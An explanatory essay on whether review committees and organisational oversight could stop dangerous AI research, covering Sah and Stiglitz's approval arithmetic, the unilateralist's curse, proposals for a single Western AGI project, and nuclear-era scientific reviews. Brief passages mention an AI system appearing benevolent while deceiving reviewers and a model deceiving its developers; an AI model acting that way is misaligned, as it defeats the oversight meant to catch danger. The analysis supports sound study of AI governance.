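# Organisational oversight as a check on dangerous AI research, and how research teams behave

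## What would have to be true for committees to stop dangerous research?

In organisational oversight of research, people who are not carrying out a project examine it and have some say over whether it continues. Hospitals, universities, government agencies and companies usually do this through a review committee, which approves, changes, delays or refuses a project, or advises someone who can. A funding panel only decides, or advises on, which research proposals receive money. Managers, boards of directors and ordinary staff also exercise oversight, often without any formal procedure.

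Some people expect organisational oversight to protect the world from a dangerous AI project. They reason that such a project would need a great deal of money, a string of approvals and hundreds of people. Somebody among the investors, managers and engineers would notice the danger, and somebody with authority would stop the work. This argument is serious because it assumes only that the project is too big to go forward without the cooperation of many people, any of whom might object. Those people wouldn't have to be heroic or unusually wise.

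The argument works best where research is expensive. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) reviews *Catastrophe* (2004), a book by the American judge and law professor Richard Posner about risks that could end civilisation. One of Posner's cases was a particle collider that had a very remote theoretical chance of setting off a chain reaction and destroying the Earth. Parson argued that society could stop such research if it wanted to, because the machines are so large and costly that the decision falls clearly under public control. Research that could produce engineered diseases is harder to stop because the relevant skills are cheap and widespread, and the same knowledge has beneficial uses.

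Training a frontier model, meaning an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, looks more like the collider because it takes huge numbers of specialised chips that few organisations can pay for. The resemblance weakens after training, since the finished model is a computer file that costs almost nothing to copy. The collider is also limited reassurance, because the authorities in America and Europe could have stopped it and went ahead.

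### Proposals for AI review boards

Posner proposed a "science court" of experts to review dangerous government projects, and a federal review board with the power to forbid any research that posed an "undue risk" to human survival, according to *Risky Business*, Slate's review of his book. He wrote in one chapter, *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, that the necessary measures "cannot be left to scientists". Slate's reviewer doubted that America would adopt much of this, and thought that people who see risks differently have to settle the matter through politics. Posner hardly considered AI, because he thought superintelligent machines were decades away.

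*Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2013) proposes that a team of AI experts with training in ethics review each AI research proposal. Work on narrow AI, such as software for sorting mail or checking spelling, could go ahead. Work that might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the paper's term for AI at roughly human ability or above, would face restrictions ranging from supervision through funding limits to a complete ban. Yampolskiy and Fox were encouraged by two precedents: the boards that have reviewed medical and social research at universities since the 1970s, and the safety rules that biologists drew up for recombinant DNA at the Asilomar conference in 1975. They thought both had worked, even though the university boards had "limited formal enforcement power".

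That sorting rule is out of date. A single general-purpose model can now sort mail, check spelling and do many other tasks, so a board applying the test today would have to classify most leading AI research as restricted. Yampolskiy and Fox also did not settle who would appoint the boards or how a ban would be enforced.

One plan from the same period called for an international treaty requiring states to regulate a line of research, or even prohibit it for a time, once an expert body judged it worrying enough. Some people wanted governments to leave AI development alone and pay for safety research instead. Another plan relied on a funder that would back promising teams working on safe designs and cut off those that made no progress, which would make the funding panel the main check.

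In *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, Jordan (2019) pointed out that none of this amounted to a working design, and then supplied one. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank in Washington, published it. Institutions would have local committees of at least seven people, including some with AI expertise and at least one from outside the institution. A federal committee would sit above them. The committees would judge only the risk of harm from particular projects, not the value of AI research in general. Jordan took most of the structure from the committees that oversee recombinant DNA work, including a scale of four risk groups. The scale runs from Group 1, which includes software that adjusts a game to its player, to Group 4, which includes a superintelligent system that could copy itself beyond human control.

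The amount of review rises with the risk. Teaching demonstrations on isolated systems need no review. Researchers only have to notify the local committee of group 1 projects, but they need its approval before starting group 2 projects. The federal committee reviews some pilot studies with volunteers and all projects in groups 3 and 4.

Jordan's scheme leaves it unclear what the federal committee could do at that point. For several kinds of project the committee only gives advice, which the decision-maker may reject. For the most dangerous kind, the scheme lists "review", where the biosafety rules that Jordan adapted have "review and approval". The omission may be accidental, but it matters because the committee could stop a project only if the project needed its approval.

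Jordan returned to the problem of authority two years later in *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence Review in a Soft Law Environment* (2021), and observed that people had borrowed the idea of a review board from medicine without the legal authority that makes medical boards effective. In the United States, those boards operate under a common rule that 22 federal agencies have agreed on. An AI company's own committee has no comparable legal authority unless a legislature provides it.

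### Would a board only slow the careful?

An early objection to these proposals was that a board restrains only the teams that submit to it, and those are probably the more careful ones. While they wait for permission, a less scrupulous team may develop the same technology first. The objection is stronger in a race, where time spent on precautions reduces a team's chance of winning. Each developer can tell itself that if it declines a risk, somebody else will take it. A board that can ban research also holds a lot of power, and somebody has to make sure it doesn't abuse that power.

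Others drew nearly the opposite lesson and would rather see AI researchers gathered into large, closely monitored, bureaucratic organisations that move slowly under mandatory oversight. A lone inventor answers to nobody and may announce a breakthrough before anyone can ask whether to keep it quiet. On this view, much of the value of a big organisation comes from the slowness its own engineers complain about. Moving researchers into such organisations would be difficult because small groups have little reason to give up their independence.

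Much of this disagreement depends on how close the rivals are. After a six-month review, a careful team would still be well ahead of a competitor that had been two years behind, but it would lose its lead over one that had been two weeks behind. The case for large organisations also depends on whether they use the supervision they have. A committee that reports to the executive whose project it is reviewing adds less safety than people might expect.

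### Where a review could sit in an AI project

A frontier AI project has roughly five steps: funding, training, testing, internal deployment and release. An organisation could put a review stage before any of them, so that the project continues only with approval.

Investors, a parent company or a government can stop a project at the start by refusing to pay for chips, electricity and staff. But the model doesn't exist yet, so they can judge only the plan and the team's record.

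Then engineers train the model. They run a program on thousands of chips, often for months, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and complete tasks. Reviewers could examine the plan before the run starts. They could also step in partway through, because engineers save copies of the model during training and can test them.

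Most people picture the review happening during testing, when staff, and sometimes outsiders, try to find out what the model can do, including whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Several leading companies have a safety framework, a set of published rules that specify which precautions a model requires based on the capabilities measured in testing.

Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own work, before or without public release. Employees may have the model write code, run experiments or help build its successor, and outsiders may not know the model exists. A committee that meets only before release will miss this step. Companies release models mainly by offering access over the internet, which they can later withdraw, or by publishing the weights, which is irreversible.

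In practice the steps overlap. Engineers test half-trained versions, and colleagues start using a model while others are still testing it. An AI project therefore has no clear point at which exposure begins, as a drug trial does when the first patient takes the drug, and a model that can act on a computer network can do damage during a test. Jordan's design shows how much the timing of a review matters. Nearly all its examples concern tests, pilot studies or deployment, and none involves training a large model. A training run would need approval only if somebody had assigned the model to a risk group before it existed.

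### Five conditions

For oversight to stop a dangerous project at any of these points, and to prevent the harm by doing so, five things have to be true:

1. The danger shows before the harm.
2. Somebody tells the reviewers.
3. The reviewers judge the danger correctly.
4. They have the power to stop the work, and they keep that power when they use it.
5. Nobody else goes ahead.

People who expect committees to stop dangerous research usually say that somebody would notice. That covers the first condition and perhaps half of the second, and they take the rest for granted. But all five have to hold. If each held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would hold only about six times in ten.

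Some dangers give no early sign. With the collider, as Parson pointed out, the investigation itself creates the risk, so no smaller, safer version of the experiment would settle the question. AI poses a further difficulty because, as Yampolskiy and Fox warned, a sufficiently capable system might appear benevolent when it was not. If people could not detect the deception, the system's good behaviour would do more harm than good, because reviewers would become less careful.

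Even when a danger is visible, the committee has to find out about it. Reviewers know mostly what applicants tell them, and in Jordan's design researchers describe their own system, its risks and its network connections on the application form. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, goes further by requiring committees to be independent of the researcher and the sponsor, and by giving them the right to monitor ongoing studies. Engineers inside a company will usually see trouble long before any committee does, but whether they report it depends on what they think will happen to them and to the report.

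Reviewers can wrongly approve a dangerous project or wrongly refuse a safe one. Cost-benefit analysis, which Posner hoped would help, may settle little, as his treatment of the collider shows. He put the benefits at $250 million a year, which gave the project a net benefit of $400 million over its life before counting the risk of catastrophe. He then assumed that a catastrophe would cost $600 trillion and had a one in ten million chance of happening each year. Over ten years, with future losses discounted, the expected loss was $500 million, so the collider failed by $100 million. Parson redid the calculation with a different published upper limit on the probability, one in 500 million a year. The expected loss fell to $10 million and the collider passed. Parson thought such figures were unlikely to be decisive, except when people construct them afterwards to justify a choice they have already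 made.

A committee's judgement can also get worse over time. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalisation of deviance" for what happens when a group gradually accepts warning signs as normal because no disaster has followed. A committee that has approved the same odd result four times will find it hard to refuse it a fifth time.

A committee with a veto can stop a project by refusing it, and anyone who wants to continue must then persuade the committee. If the committee can only advise, the project continues until the decision-maker agrees to stop it, and reviewers have to argue against a schedule and a budget. Advice can still influence the decision, especially if it is public and ignoring it would be embarrassing. Even a veto won't reliably stop important projects if a chief executive can replace the committee or rewrite its rules after its first refusal. Medical boards have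 outside support. In the United States, researchers who skip review risk a charge of misconduct, and journals may reject or retract their work, but a company that doesn't need journals has little to fear from those penalties.

The last condition is that other organisations also stop, which no single organisation can control. A refusal inside one company binds only that company. Posner's federal board would have bound researchers in the United States, but as Jordan noted, AI projects routinely cross national borders. Stopping one project may still be very useful if rivals are far behind and somebody uses the time to make the technology safer. But this only delays the danger, and people who expect an organisation to stop a dangerous project usually expect more than a delay.

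## How does the design of a review process change what it stops?

Whether a committee refuses a dangerous project depends on how well its members judge the danger and on how many of them have to agree. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out how much the second factor matters. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of organising people who make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project passes from one reviewer to the next and goes ahead only if all of them approve it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, and a project that one reviewer turns down can go to another. Sah and Stiglitz were describing whole economies, with a planning bureaucracy as the hierarchy and a market of competing firms as the polyarchy. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds committees, where every member examines the project and it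 needs a set number of votes to go ahead.

### The same reviewers under different rules

Suppose each reviewer approves a safe project with probability 0.9 and a dangerous one with probability 0.4. These numbers are invented, and real reviewers may do better or much worse. Suppose also that the reviewers' mistakes are independent, meaning that one reviewer's error doesn't make another's more likely.

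Suppose two reviewers judge projects independently, and each approves 90% of safe projects and 40% of dangerous ones. If both must agree, they approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of safe projects and 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of dangerous ones. If either can approve a project alone, it fails only when both refuse it, so they approve 1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 99% of safe projects and 1 − (0.6 × 0.6) = 64% of dangerous ones, four times as many dangerous projects as when both must agree.

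Sah and Stiglitz's general formula covers any committee. If it has *n* members, each approves a project with probability *p*, and the project needs at least *k* approvals, then

P(approval) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *n*. The formula adds up the chances of getting exactly *k* approvals, exactly *k* + 1, and so on. A hierarchy has *k* = *n* and a polyarchy has *k* = 1.

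| Rule | Safe projects approved | Dangerous projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 40% |
| Both of two | 81% | 16% |
| Either of two | 99% | 64% |
| Three of five | 99% | 32% |
| Four of five | 92% | 9% |
| All five | 59% | 1% |

Requiring four votes out of five approves more of the safe projects and fewer of the dangerous ones than requiring approval from both reviewers in a two-person hierarchy. But it takes more of people's time, because all five members read every application. In the hierarchy, the second reviewer reads only what the first has passed, so a dangerous project gets an average of 1.4 readings and a safe one 1.9. Committee members can all read at once, though, while Sah and Stiglitz noted that a hierarchy takes longest to decide, which is a disadvantage when a competitor might get there first.

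The best rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. With two reviewers, the choice of rule affects only the projects they disagree about, which are 18% of the safe ones and 48% of the dangerous ones. If ten out of 100 projects are dangerous, the reviewers would disagree about roughly 16 safe ones and five dangerous ones. Refusing all of these is worthwhile if a dangerous project does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a safe one does good. With five reviewers, requiring all five to approve is better than requiring only four if a dangerous project does more than about 38 times as much harm as a safe one does good.

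If "dangerous" means that a project could kill a very large number of people, the ratio is far above 38 and the committee should require unanimity. It would then refuse 41% of safe projects, and few organisations would tolerate that for long. A company also has a reason to choose a looser rule than the public would want, because it keeps much of the profit from a safe project while other people bear most of the harm from a catastrophe.

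The outcome of a review also depends on what happens when a reviewer doesn't respond. In the discussion-paper version of their article, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) examined rules under which a project goes ahead unless somebody vetoes it. Letting either of two reviewers veto a project is formally the same as requiring both to approve it, but the veto rule needs more communication because a reviewer who rejects a project has to make sure the others know. If a reviewer is on holiday, a company that releases a model unless someone objects by Friday will release it, while a company that requires every reviewer's signature will wait.

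### A test on mutual funds

This theory is hard to test because organisations rarely record the projects they reject, let alone how those projects would have turned out. Mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy shares, are an exception. American funds have to disclose their holdings, and anyone can look up how the shares they didn't buy later performed.

Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, studied 153,457 decisions to buy by 609 funds between late 2004 and early 2007. One manager ran each of 324 funds. Another 233 were centralised, meaning several managers had to agree, and 52 were decentralised, meaning several managers each bought independently. Csaszar took this information from descriptions by the research firm Morningstar. If a description named several managers but didn't explain how they worked together, Csaszar assumed they decided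 by consensus.

Csaszar counted a false approval when a fund bought a share that did worse than the average of the shares it usually chose from, and a false refusal when it passed over one that did better. To make funds comparable, Csaszar measured each one against 100,000 randomly generated portfolios drawn from the same shares.

The results went in the direction Sah and Stiglitz predicted. Decentralised funds bought an average of 26 stocks a quarter, against 16 for centralised funds. Csaszar puts the gap at 30% to 50% after controlling for fund size, risk and type, although the regression coefficients imply more than 70%. Decentralised funds also scored 0.15 to 0.18 standard deviations higher on false approvals and 0.15 to 0.17 lower on false refusals. In a simulation, a fall of 0.15 in false refusals raised the annual return from 10% to 11.3%, other things being equal.

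But the extra bad purchases cancelled out the gain, and the two kinds of error added up to about the same total under all three structures. Share prices are so hard to predict that the managers had almost no skill at picking good shares, so changing the structure just swapped one kind of error for the other. If AI reviewers are about as good at recognising a dangerous model as fund managers are at recognising a good share, a stricter rule will stop more dangerous projects only because it stops more projects of every kind.

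The effect was also small. Structure alone explained less than 1% of the variation in either kind of error, and it had no detectable effect on selling, which managers told Csaszar was often semi-automatic. Funds hardly ever changed structure, so Csaszar couldn't compare the same fund under different structures, and something else about the decentralised funds could account for part of the difference. *The Leadership Effect*, by Patel, Sarkissian and Xia, found that egalitarian teams earned higher returns and picked shares more skilfully than hierarchical ones, according to Institutional Investor's *Mutual Fund Teams That Are More Democratic Outperform Their Autocratic Peers*. This doesn't contradict Csaszar, because an egalitarian team can still require everyone to agree.

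### When reviewers make the same mistake

The figures in the table assume that reviewers are independent, which is unlikely when they work at the same company. They read the same test results, had much the same training and may report to the same executive. If the tests missed something, every reviewer who relies on them will miss it too.

Suppose the two reviewers share a single judgement half the time and judge separately the other half. When both must agree, the chance of a false approval rises from 16% to (0.5 × 0.4) + (0.5 × 0.16) = 28%. Adding more reviewers of the same kind hardly helps. If a hundred people had to agree, and all of them shared one judgement half the time, they would still approve 20% of dangerous projects, because that shared judgement would be wrong 40% of the time.

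Sah and Stiglitz wrote that if evaluating projects cost nothing, organisations could easily make perfect decisions. That is right when reviewers' errors are independent. In the example, about 90% of members would vote for a safe project and about 40% for a dangerous one, so a huge committee that required, say, 65% of the votes would almost never go wrong. When reviewers share errors, no amount of extra reviewing makes their decisions perfect. A company would do better to add one outsider who runs different tests than ten colleagues who read the same report.

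Reviewers may also become less strict when they aren't alone. Sah and Stiglitz showed in the discussion paper that a reviewer in a hierarchy can rationally set a lower bar than one in a polyarchy, because the other reviewer provides a second check. In the example, if each of the two reviewers approved 63% of dangerous projects instead of 40%, together they would let through 40%, the same as one careful reviewer alone.

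This may explain how companies survive very long chains of approval. Csaszar mentions that new product proposals at Procter & Gamble often went through more than 40 reviews before reaching the chief executive. If each reviewer had independently approved good proposals nine times in ten, fewer than 2% of them would have survived, so most of those reviews can't have been independent vetoes of that kind.

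### Asking again

Sah and Stiglitz assumed that no reviewer would see the same project twice, but real applicants often resubmit after a refusal. Suppose a team submits the same dangerous project three times to the two reviewers who must both agree, and each hearing independently has a 16% chance of approving it. The chance that the project eventually gets through is 1 − 0.84³, or about 41%. After ten hearings it would be 83%. A strict rule with unlimited appeals comes to resemble a polyarchy, because the team needs only one approval.

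Repeated hearings of a project are rarely independent. Reviewers who remember why they refused it will probably refuse it again for the same reason, which keeps the true figure below 41%. But applicants learn from a refusal what to leave out next time. Members also leave the committee, and their replacements may not know why it refused the project. A committee can guard against this by refusing to rehear a project without new evidence.

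In AI development, it is difficult to say what counts as the same project, because a developer can return to the committee with a slightly different model or an extra safeguard. If the change has removed the danger, as it sometimes does, the committee should approve the project. But somebody has to check, and the people who made the change are usually the ones who most want approval.

### Ten companies and the unilateralist's curse

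The same arithmetic applies when the reviews take place in different companies. Suppose ten companies could each build the same dangerous system, and each has two independent reviewers who must both agree. Each company has a 16% chance of a false approval, but the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 83%. Although each company runs a hierarchy internally, the ten together form a polyarchy, because approval at any one of them is enough for the system to be built.

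To get the combined chance below 10%, all ten companies would have to cut their rates of false approval to about 1% each. In the example, that means requiring all five reviewers to agree, which would also reject 41% of safe projects.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when several people can each do something that affects everyone, and each decides based on their own estimate of whether it would do good. Even if they all want the best for everyone and are right on average, the most optimistic of them will act. In 1859, Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that they "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same and hadn't, but it took only one, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

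The idea comes from auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winning bidder may well have paid too much, because everybody else thought the item was worth less. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, if each of *N* people has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that somebody acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In one of their illustrations, *p* is about 16%, almost the same as for the two reviewers, and the chance of a harmful action is about half with only four people.

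Ten AI companies will probably often be right or wrong together, because they hire from the same pool of people and read the same research. Shared mistakes weaken a committee that needs unanimity, but here they make it less likely that at least one company goes ahead. If all ten always reached the same verdict, that chance would fall from 83% back to 16%, although when they were wrong, all ten would go ahead. However, Bostrom and colleagues assumed that everyone acts for the common good. Companies also want to make money and beat each other, and that rivalry may lead them to take more risk.

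Bostrom and colleagues proposed that people in this position should hold back more than their own judgement suggests. They could pool their evidence, take a majority vote, or demand a bigger margin of benefit before acting. In one version of the model, a person deciding alone should act whenever the estimated value is above zero. With four people, each should act only if their estimate exceeds zero by at least one standard deviation of the error. An AI company could apply this rule without talking to its competitors, but it would have to be modest about its own judgement and would lose business to any competitor that didn't hold back in the same way.

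A vote among AI companies has a selection problem. Bostrom and colleagues noticed that, in general, those able to act tend to be those who thought acting was a good idea and developed the means to do it. People who think frontier AI is too dangerous to build mostly don't found companies to build it, so a majority of AI companies would probably be more optimistic than a majority of informed people. A company might also vote while intending to ignore the result.

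The strongest objection to their proposal is historical. Bostrom and colleagues admitted that the world might not have been better off if people had always held back in this way, because much of what people now regard as progress came from dissenters. They cited Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises this admission. Bostrom and colleagues replied that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past scholars may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did some good. For a project that could end in an irreversible catastrophe, the historical record is weak evidence either way, because even if many past dissenters turned out to be right, a future one could still be disastrously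 wrong.

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. When any one person can block something good, too little of it happens. Bostrom and colleagues give vetoes in the UN Security Council as a possible example. The same problem occurs within a committee that requires unanimity, which is why five reviewers who must all agree reject so many safe projects.

### One project or several?

Governments could try to solve the problem of ten independent decisions by replacing them with one. Some people have proposed merging Western work on AGI into a single project, probably run by or with the American government. In the example, that would cut the chance of a false approval from 83% to 16%, provided the project kept the same two reviewers and asked them only once. If it asked them ten times, the chance would be back at 83%, so merging the companies helps only if the project has to treat a refusal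 as final.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the case in more detail. A single project would have no Western competitor to outrun. With all the West's computing power in one place, it might build a bigger lead over China and use some of that lead to slow down at the most dangerous point. It could also stop to study a warning sign, such as evidence that a model was deceiving its developers, without worrying that a competitor would quickly overtake it. It would probably also be harder to steal from, since there would be fewer systems to defend and a government to help defend them.

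Each of these arguments has problems. Teams within one project can still race each other, and governments could use regulation to limit racing between separate companies. Competition sometimes improves safety, because companies examine each other's systems and want to look more responsible than their rivals. China might respond by merging its own projects and speeding up. If a government had created the project to beat China, pausing it would be politically harder, however large the lead. A single project would also be a more tempting target for spies.

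Forethought's main worry is that one organisation, closely tied to one government, would have power over the most capable systems. Fewer outside experts would be able to notice if somebody had secretly built a model to serve a small group, and fewer people would have a reason to expose it. Forethought's best guess is that centralising would be bad on balance because it raises the risk of a coup or a permanent dictatorship, though it stresses how uncertain this is. That judgement depends on weighing dictatorship against losing control of AI, and nobody knows how likely either is. Someone who fears losing control more could accept most of the analysis and still prefer one project.

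If a government ran a centralised AGI project, much would depend on the project's internal checks. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no position on whether to centralise, but proposes safeguards in case it happens. A board of technical experts would have legal authority from Congress to approve or refuse the training of new models and any expansion of what they are allowed to do. The project would have to make a positive case for safety at each checkpoint. Technical staff as well as leaders would be able to trigger an emergency pause. A risk monitoring team would work separately from the people managing the risks, which should make it less likely that everyone makes the same mistake. Teams would report to the board at regular intervals, whenever they had scaled up computing by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of worrying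 abilities.

This is a much better design than two colleagues signing a form. It makes the project hard to approve and easy to stop, which is appropriate when false approvals do far more harm than false refusals. But Forethought doubts that checks like these would survive once the project became very powerful. Competing companies have to keep offering the public access to good systems or lose customers, whereas a central project's restraints would be policies that its leaders could reverse. Congress would have to be willing to enforce the board's refusal against a project that the government had set up to win.

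## Did scientific committees slow nuclear weapons or risky physics?

During the Second World War, the United States ran a central project, the Manhattan Project, to build the atomic bomb before an enemy did, and it succeeded. Many of the project's scientists feared that Germany would build one first. Committees of scientists examined the idea of a bomb several times before the government spent large sums on it.

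### What the early reviews asked

In October 1939 President Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee in response to a letter that Albert Einstein had signed at the urging of the physicist Leo Szilard. Lyman Briggs, the head of a government standards laboratory, led the committee. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes a badly run committee with few resources and three years of very slow progress. The programme spent $15 million in those years and about $1.8 billion over the next three, and at its peak it employed some 125,000 people.

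Some of the delay occurred because Briggs filed away a British report without showing it to his scientists. The report, sent to Washington in 1941 by a committee codenamed MAUD, concluded that a bomb was practical. Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered. He told Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley about the British results, and both men pressed for a bigger effort.

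Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, asked the National Academy of Sciences for an outside opinion. A committee under Arthur Compton, a physicist at the University of Chicago, reported three times in 1941. The May and July reports gave Bush little reason to expect a bomb soon. In November, after the British results had arrived, the committee concluded that a bomb of enormous power was feasible and urged a full effort. By then Roosevelt had told Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost.

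The first two reviews probably delayed the programme by some months, and Ord lists Bush alongside Briggs among the people who held it back. The third helped the programme grow by giving Bush the scientific authority to ask for far more money. The delay came from doubts about whether a bomb would work in time to affect the war, not from concern about its danger. Once the reviewers thought it would, they had no reason left to refuse. A committee that considers only whether a project will succeed will approve a dangerous one as soon as it looks practical.

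The cost estimates were also much too low. The MAUD committee thought a plant making ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million, and the American plants cost more than 40 times that. An accurate estimate might have done more to stop the bomb in 1941 than any argument about its dangers.

Roosevelt gave the question of what to do with the bomb to a small political committee, and Bush told the scientists not to discuss policy. Ord thinks this was a large mistake, because the scientists did much of the best thinking on the subject. He would have asked them for written advice and left the politicians free to ignore it.

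### Would a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, led a group of physicists studying bomb designs. Edward Teller pointed out that a nuclear explosion would produce heat without precedent on Earth. He wondered whether it could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air or hydrogen nuclei in the sea. Fusion releases energy, so if each reaction heated its surroundings enough to start others, fusion would spread around the world.

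Oppenheimer told Compton, his superior, who later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk the end of humanity. The group immediately did more calculations and decided that Teller's assumptions had been far too pessimistic. Very hot air loses energy as radiation, so the fire can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than that. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report, LA-602, and found that the losses always exceeded the gains.

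LA-602 was finished in August 1946, more than a year after the first test, so the decision to go ahead rested on earlier and less complete work. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the report allowed a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than it had analysed. The report called for further work because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Kent nevertheless finds the argument convincing.

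In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. She reported that he would have called off the test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent could not see where the number came from, since LA-602 contains no estimate of the probability. In 2000, through an intermediary, he asked Hans Bethe, who had been central to the original work. Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and said it was "far, far too large".

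Compton never corrected Buck's interview, so Kent infers that Compton did consider a risk of about three in a million the highest he could accept. If Buck reported him correctly, Compton alone chose that limit for everyone. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the limit amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people born later.

Compton wasn't running the test. Oppenheimer answered to General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the project. Groves answered to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, who answered to President Truman. Any of them could have stopped the test in July 1945, but all of them wanted it to succeed. Groves delayed it by an hour and a half because of rain. Nobody outside that chain of command had to approve the test.

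Ord gives the physicists credit for checking, since other teams might have dismissed the question. But secrecy ruled out external review, and the people doing the checking wanted their country to have the bomb. He would have appointed one team to make the strongest case against going ahead and another to repeat the analysis independently. He also doubts that the calculations deserved much trust. In 1954 Los Alamos scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb would explode with the force of about 5 million tonnes of TNT. The actual force was 15 million tonnes. Their prediction was too low because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would add nothing to the explosion.

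A similar worry reached the top of the German government. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, later wrote that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not assure him that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the thought. Germany dropped the idea of a wartime bomb in 1942 mainly because it would take too long and require too many scarce resources.

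### Why most scientists stayed

Szilard had tried to slow the bomb down before a bomb project existed. In March 1939 he met Teller and Enrico Fermi in New York to decide whether to publish their evidence about chain reactions. Fermi wanted to publish, but he was outvoted and gave way. Bostrom and colleagues later recommended this kind of majority vote. In this case it failed to keep the results secret, because a French team published similar ones within weeks.

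Szilard also persuaded Fermi to keep quiet about graphite, which works well for controlling a chain reaction in a reactor. German scientists had measured it wrongly and rejected it. They relied instead on heavy water, most of which came from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord thinks Fermi's silence probably helped keep them from switching to graphite. This may be the clearest case of scientists slowing a nuclear weapon by agreeing to withhold a result. It isn't conclusive, though, because Soviet scientists published the correct result in an American journal and the Germans apparently missed it, so they might have missed Fermi's too.

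Many scientists said they joined the Manhattan Project to prevent Germany from being the only country with a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, resigned after learning in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb programme. He was the only scientist to leave for that reason, and officials pressed him not to tell his colleagues why.

In 1985, Rotblat wrote about his departure and said the reason he had heard most often for staying was curiosity. People had spent years on the calculations and wanted to see whether they were right. Some said the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others privately agreed with him but worried about their careers. The test took place ten weeks after Germany surrendered in May 1945, so anyone who left at the surrender would have gone shortly before learning whether the bomb worked.

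Most of the work at Chicago was already finished, so people there had more time to think about what came next. In June 1945 the physicist James Franck and six colleagues, including Szilard, sent Stimson's office what became known as the Franck report. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy other countries' trust in America and start an arms race, and they proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. The committee advising the government on the bomb's use had a scientific panel of Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Oppenheimer. The panel considered several kinds of demonstration and reluctantly concluded that none would persuade Japan to surrender.

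Szilard then organised a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the full terms of surrender and refused them. Szilard and 69 others had signed it by 17 July, the day after the test, but it never reached Truman. Ord writes that its main effect was to encourage Groves to act against Szilard and dismiss many of the signatories.

Neither the Franck report nor the petition called for an end to building bombs. By then, the money already spent had become an argument for using them. Szilard remembered James Byrnes, who soon became Secretary of State, telling him that Congress would want to know what it had got for its two billion dollars.

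### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

By 1949 scientists had a formal channel they had lacked during the war. The General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb programme. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August, the Commission asked the committee whether America should respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to set off fusion and can be made hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb.

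All eight members at the October meeting advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. They doubted that its existing design would work and thought it would use up materials needed for atomic bombs. They also objected to the weapon itself. Six of them said America should never build it, because its only real use would be to destroy whole populations. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join America in renouncing it.

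The commissioners sided with the committee by three votes to two. Teller, Lawrence and the military chiefs lobbied for the hydrogen bomb, and Truman asked the Secretaries of State and Defense and the Commission's chairman for a recommendation. He met them for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950, asked whether the Russians could build one, and decided to go ahead. Soviet scientists were already working on fusion weapons.

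Some of the best-qualified people in the world unanimously opposed the crash programme, but their advice delayed the decision by only three months. The physics caused a longer delay. The committee had been right to doubt the design, and Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable one only in 1951. America exploded its first hydrogen device in 1952. In 1954 the Commission took away Oppenheimer's security clearance after hearings in which officials held his opposition to the hydrogen bomb against him. Later government advisers knew they might be punished for an unwelcome opinion.

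### How much power did the scientists have?

Ord takes the wartime history as evidence that individuals made a big difference. Briggs may have delayed the American programme by withholding a report, and Oliphant may have rescued it by flying to the United States. Ord credits the scientists with foresight and some notable successes, but he doesn't think their efforts clearly did good overall.

On another reading, the government would not have launched such an enormous effort without the scientists' advocacy and could not have completed it without their work, and they could have refused both. They may have brought nuclear weapons forward by as much as a decade because they believed they were in a race with Germany, which had dropped out in 1942. On this account, scientists should demand good evidence of a race before joining one.

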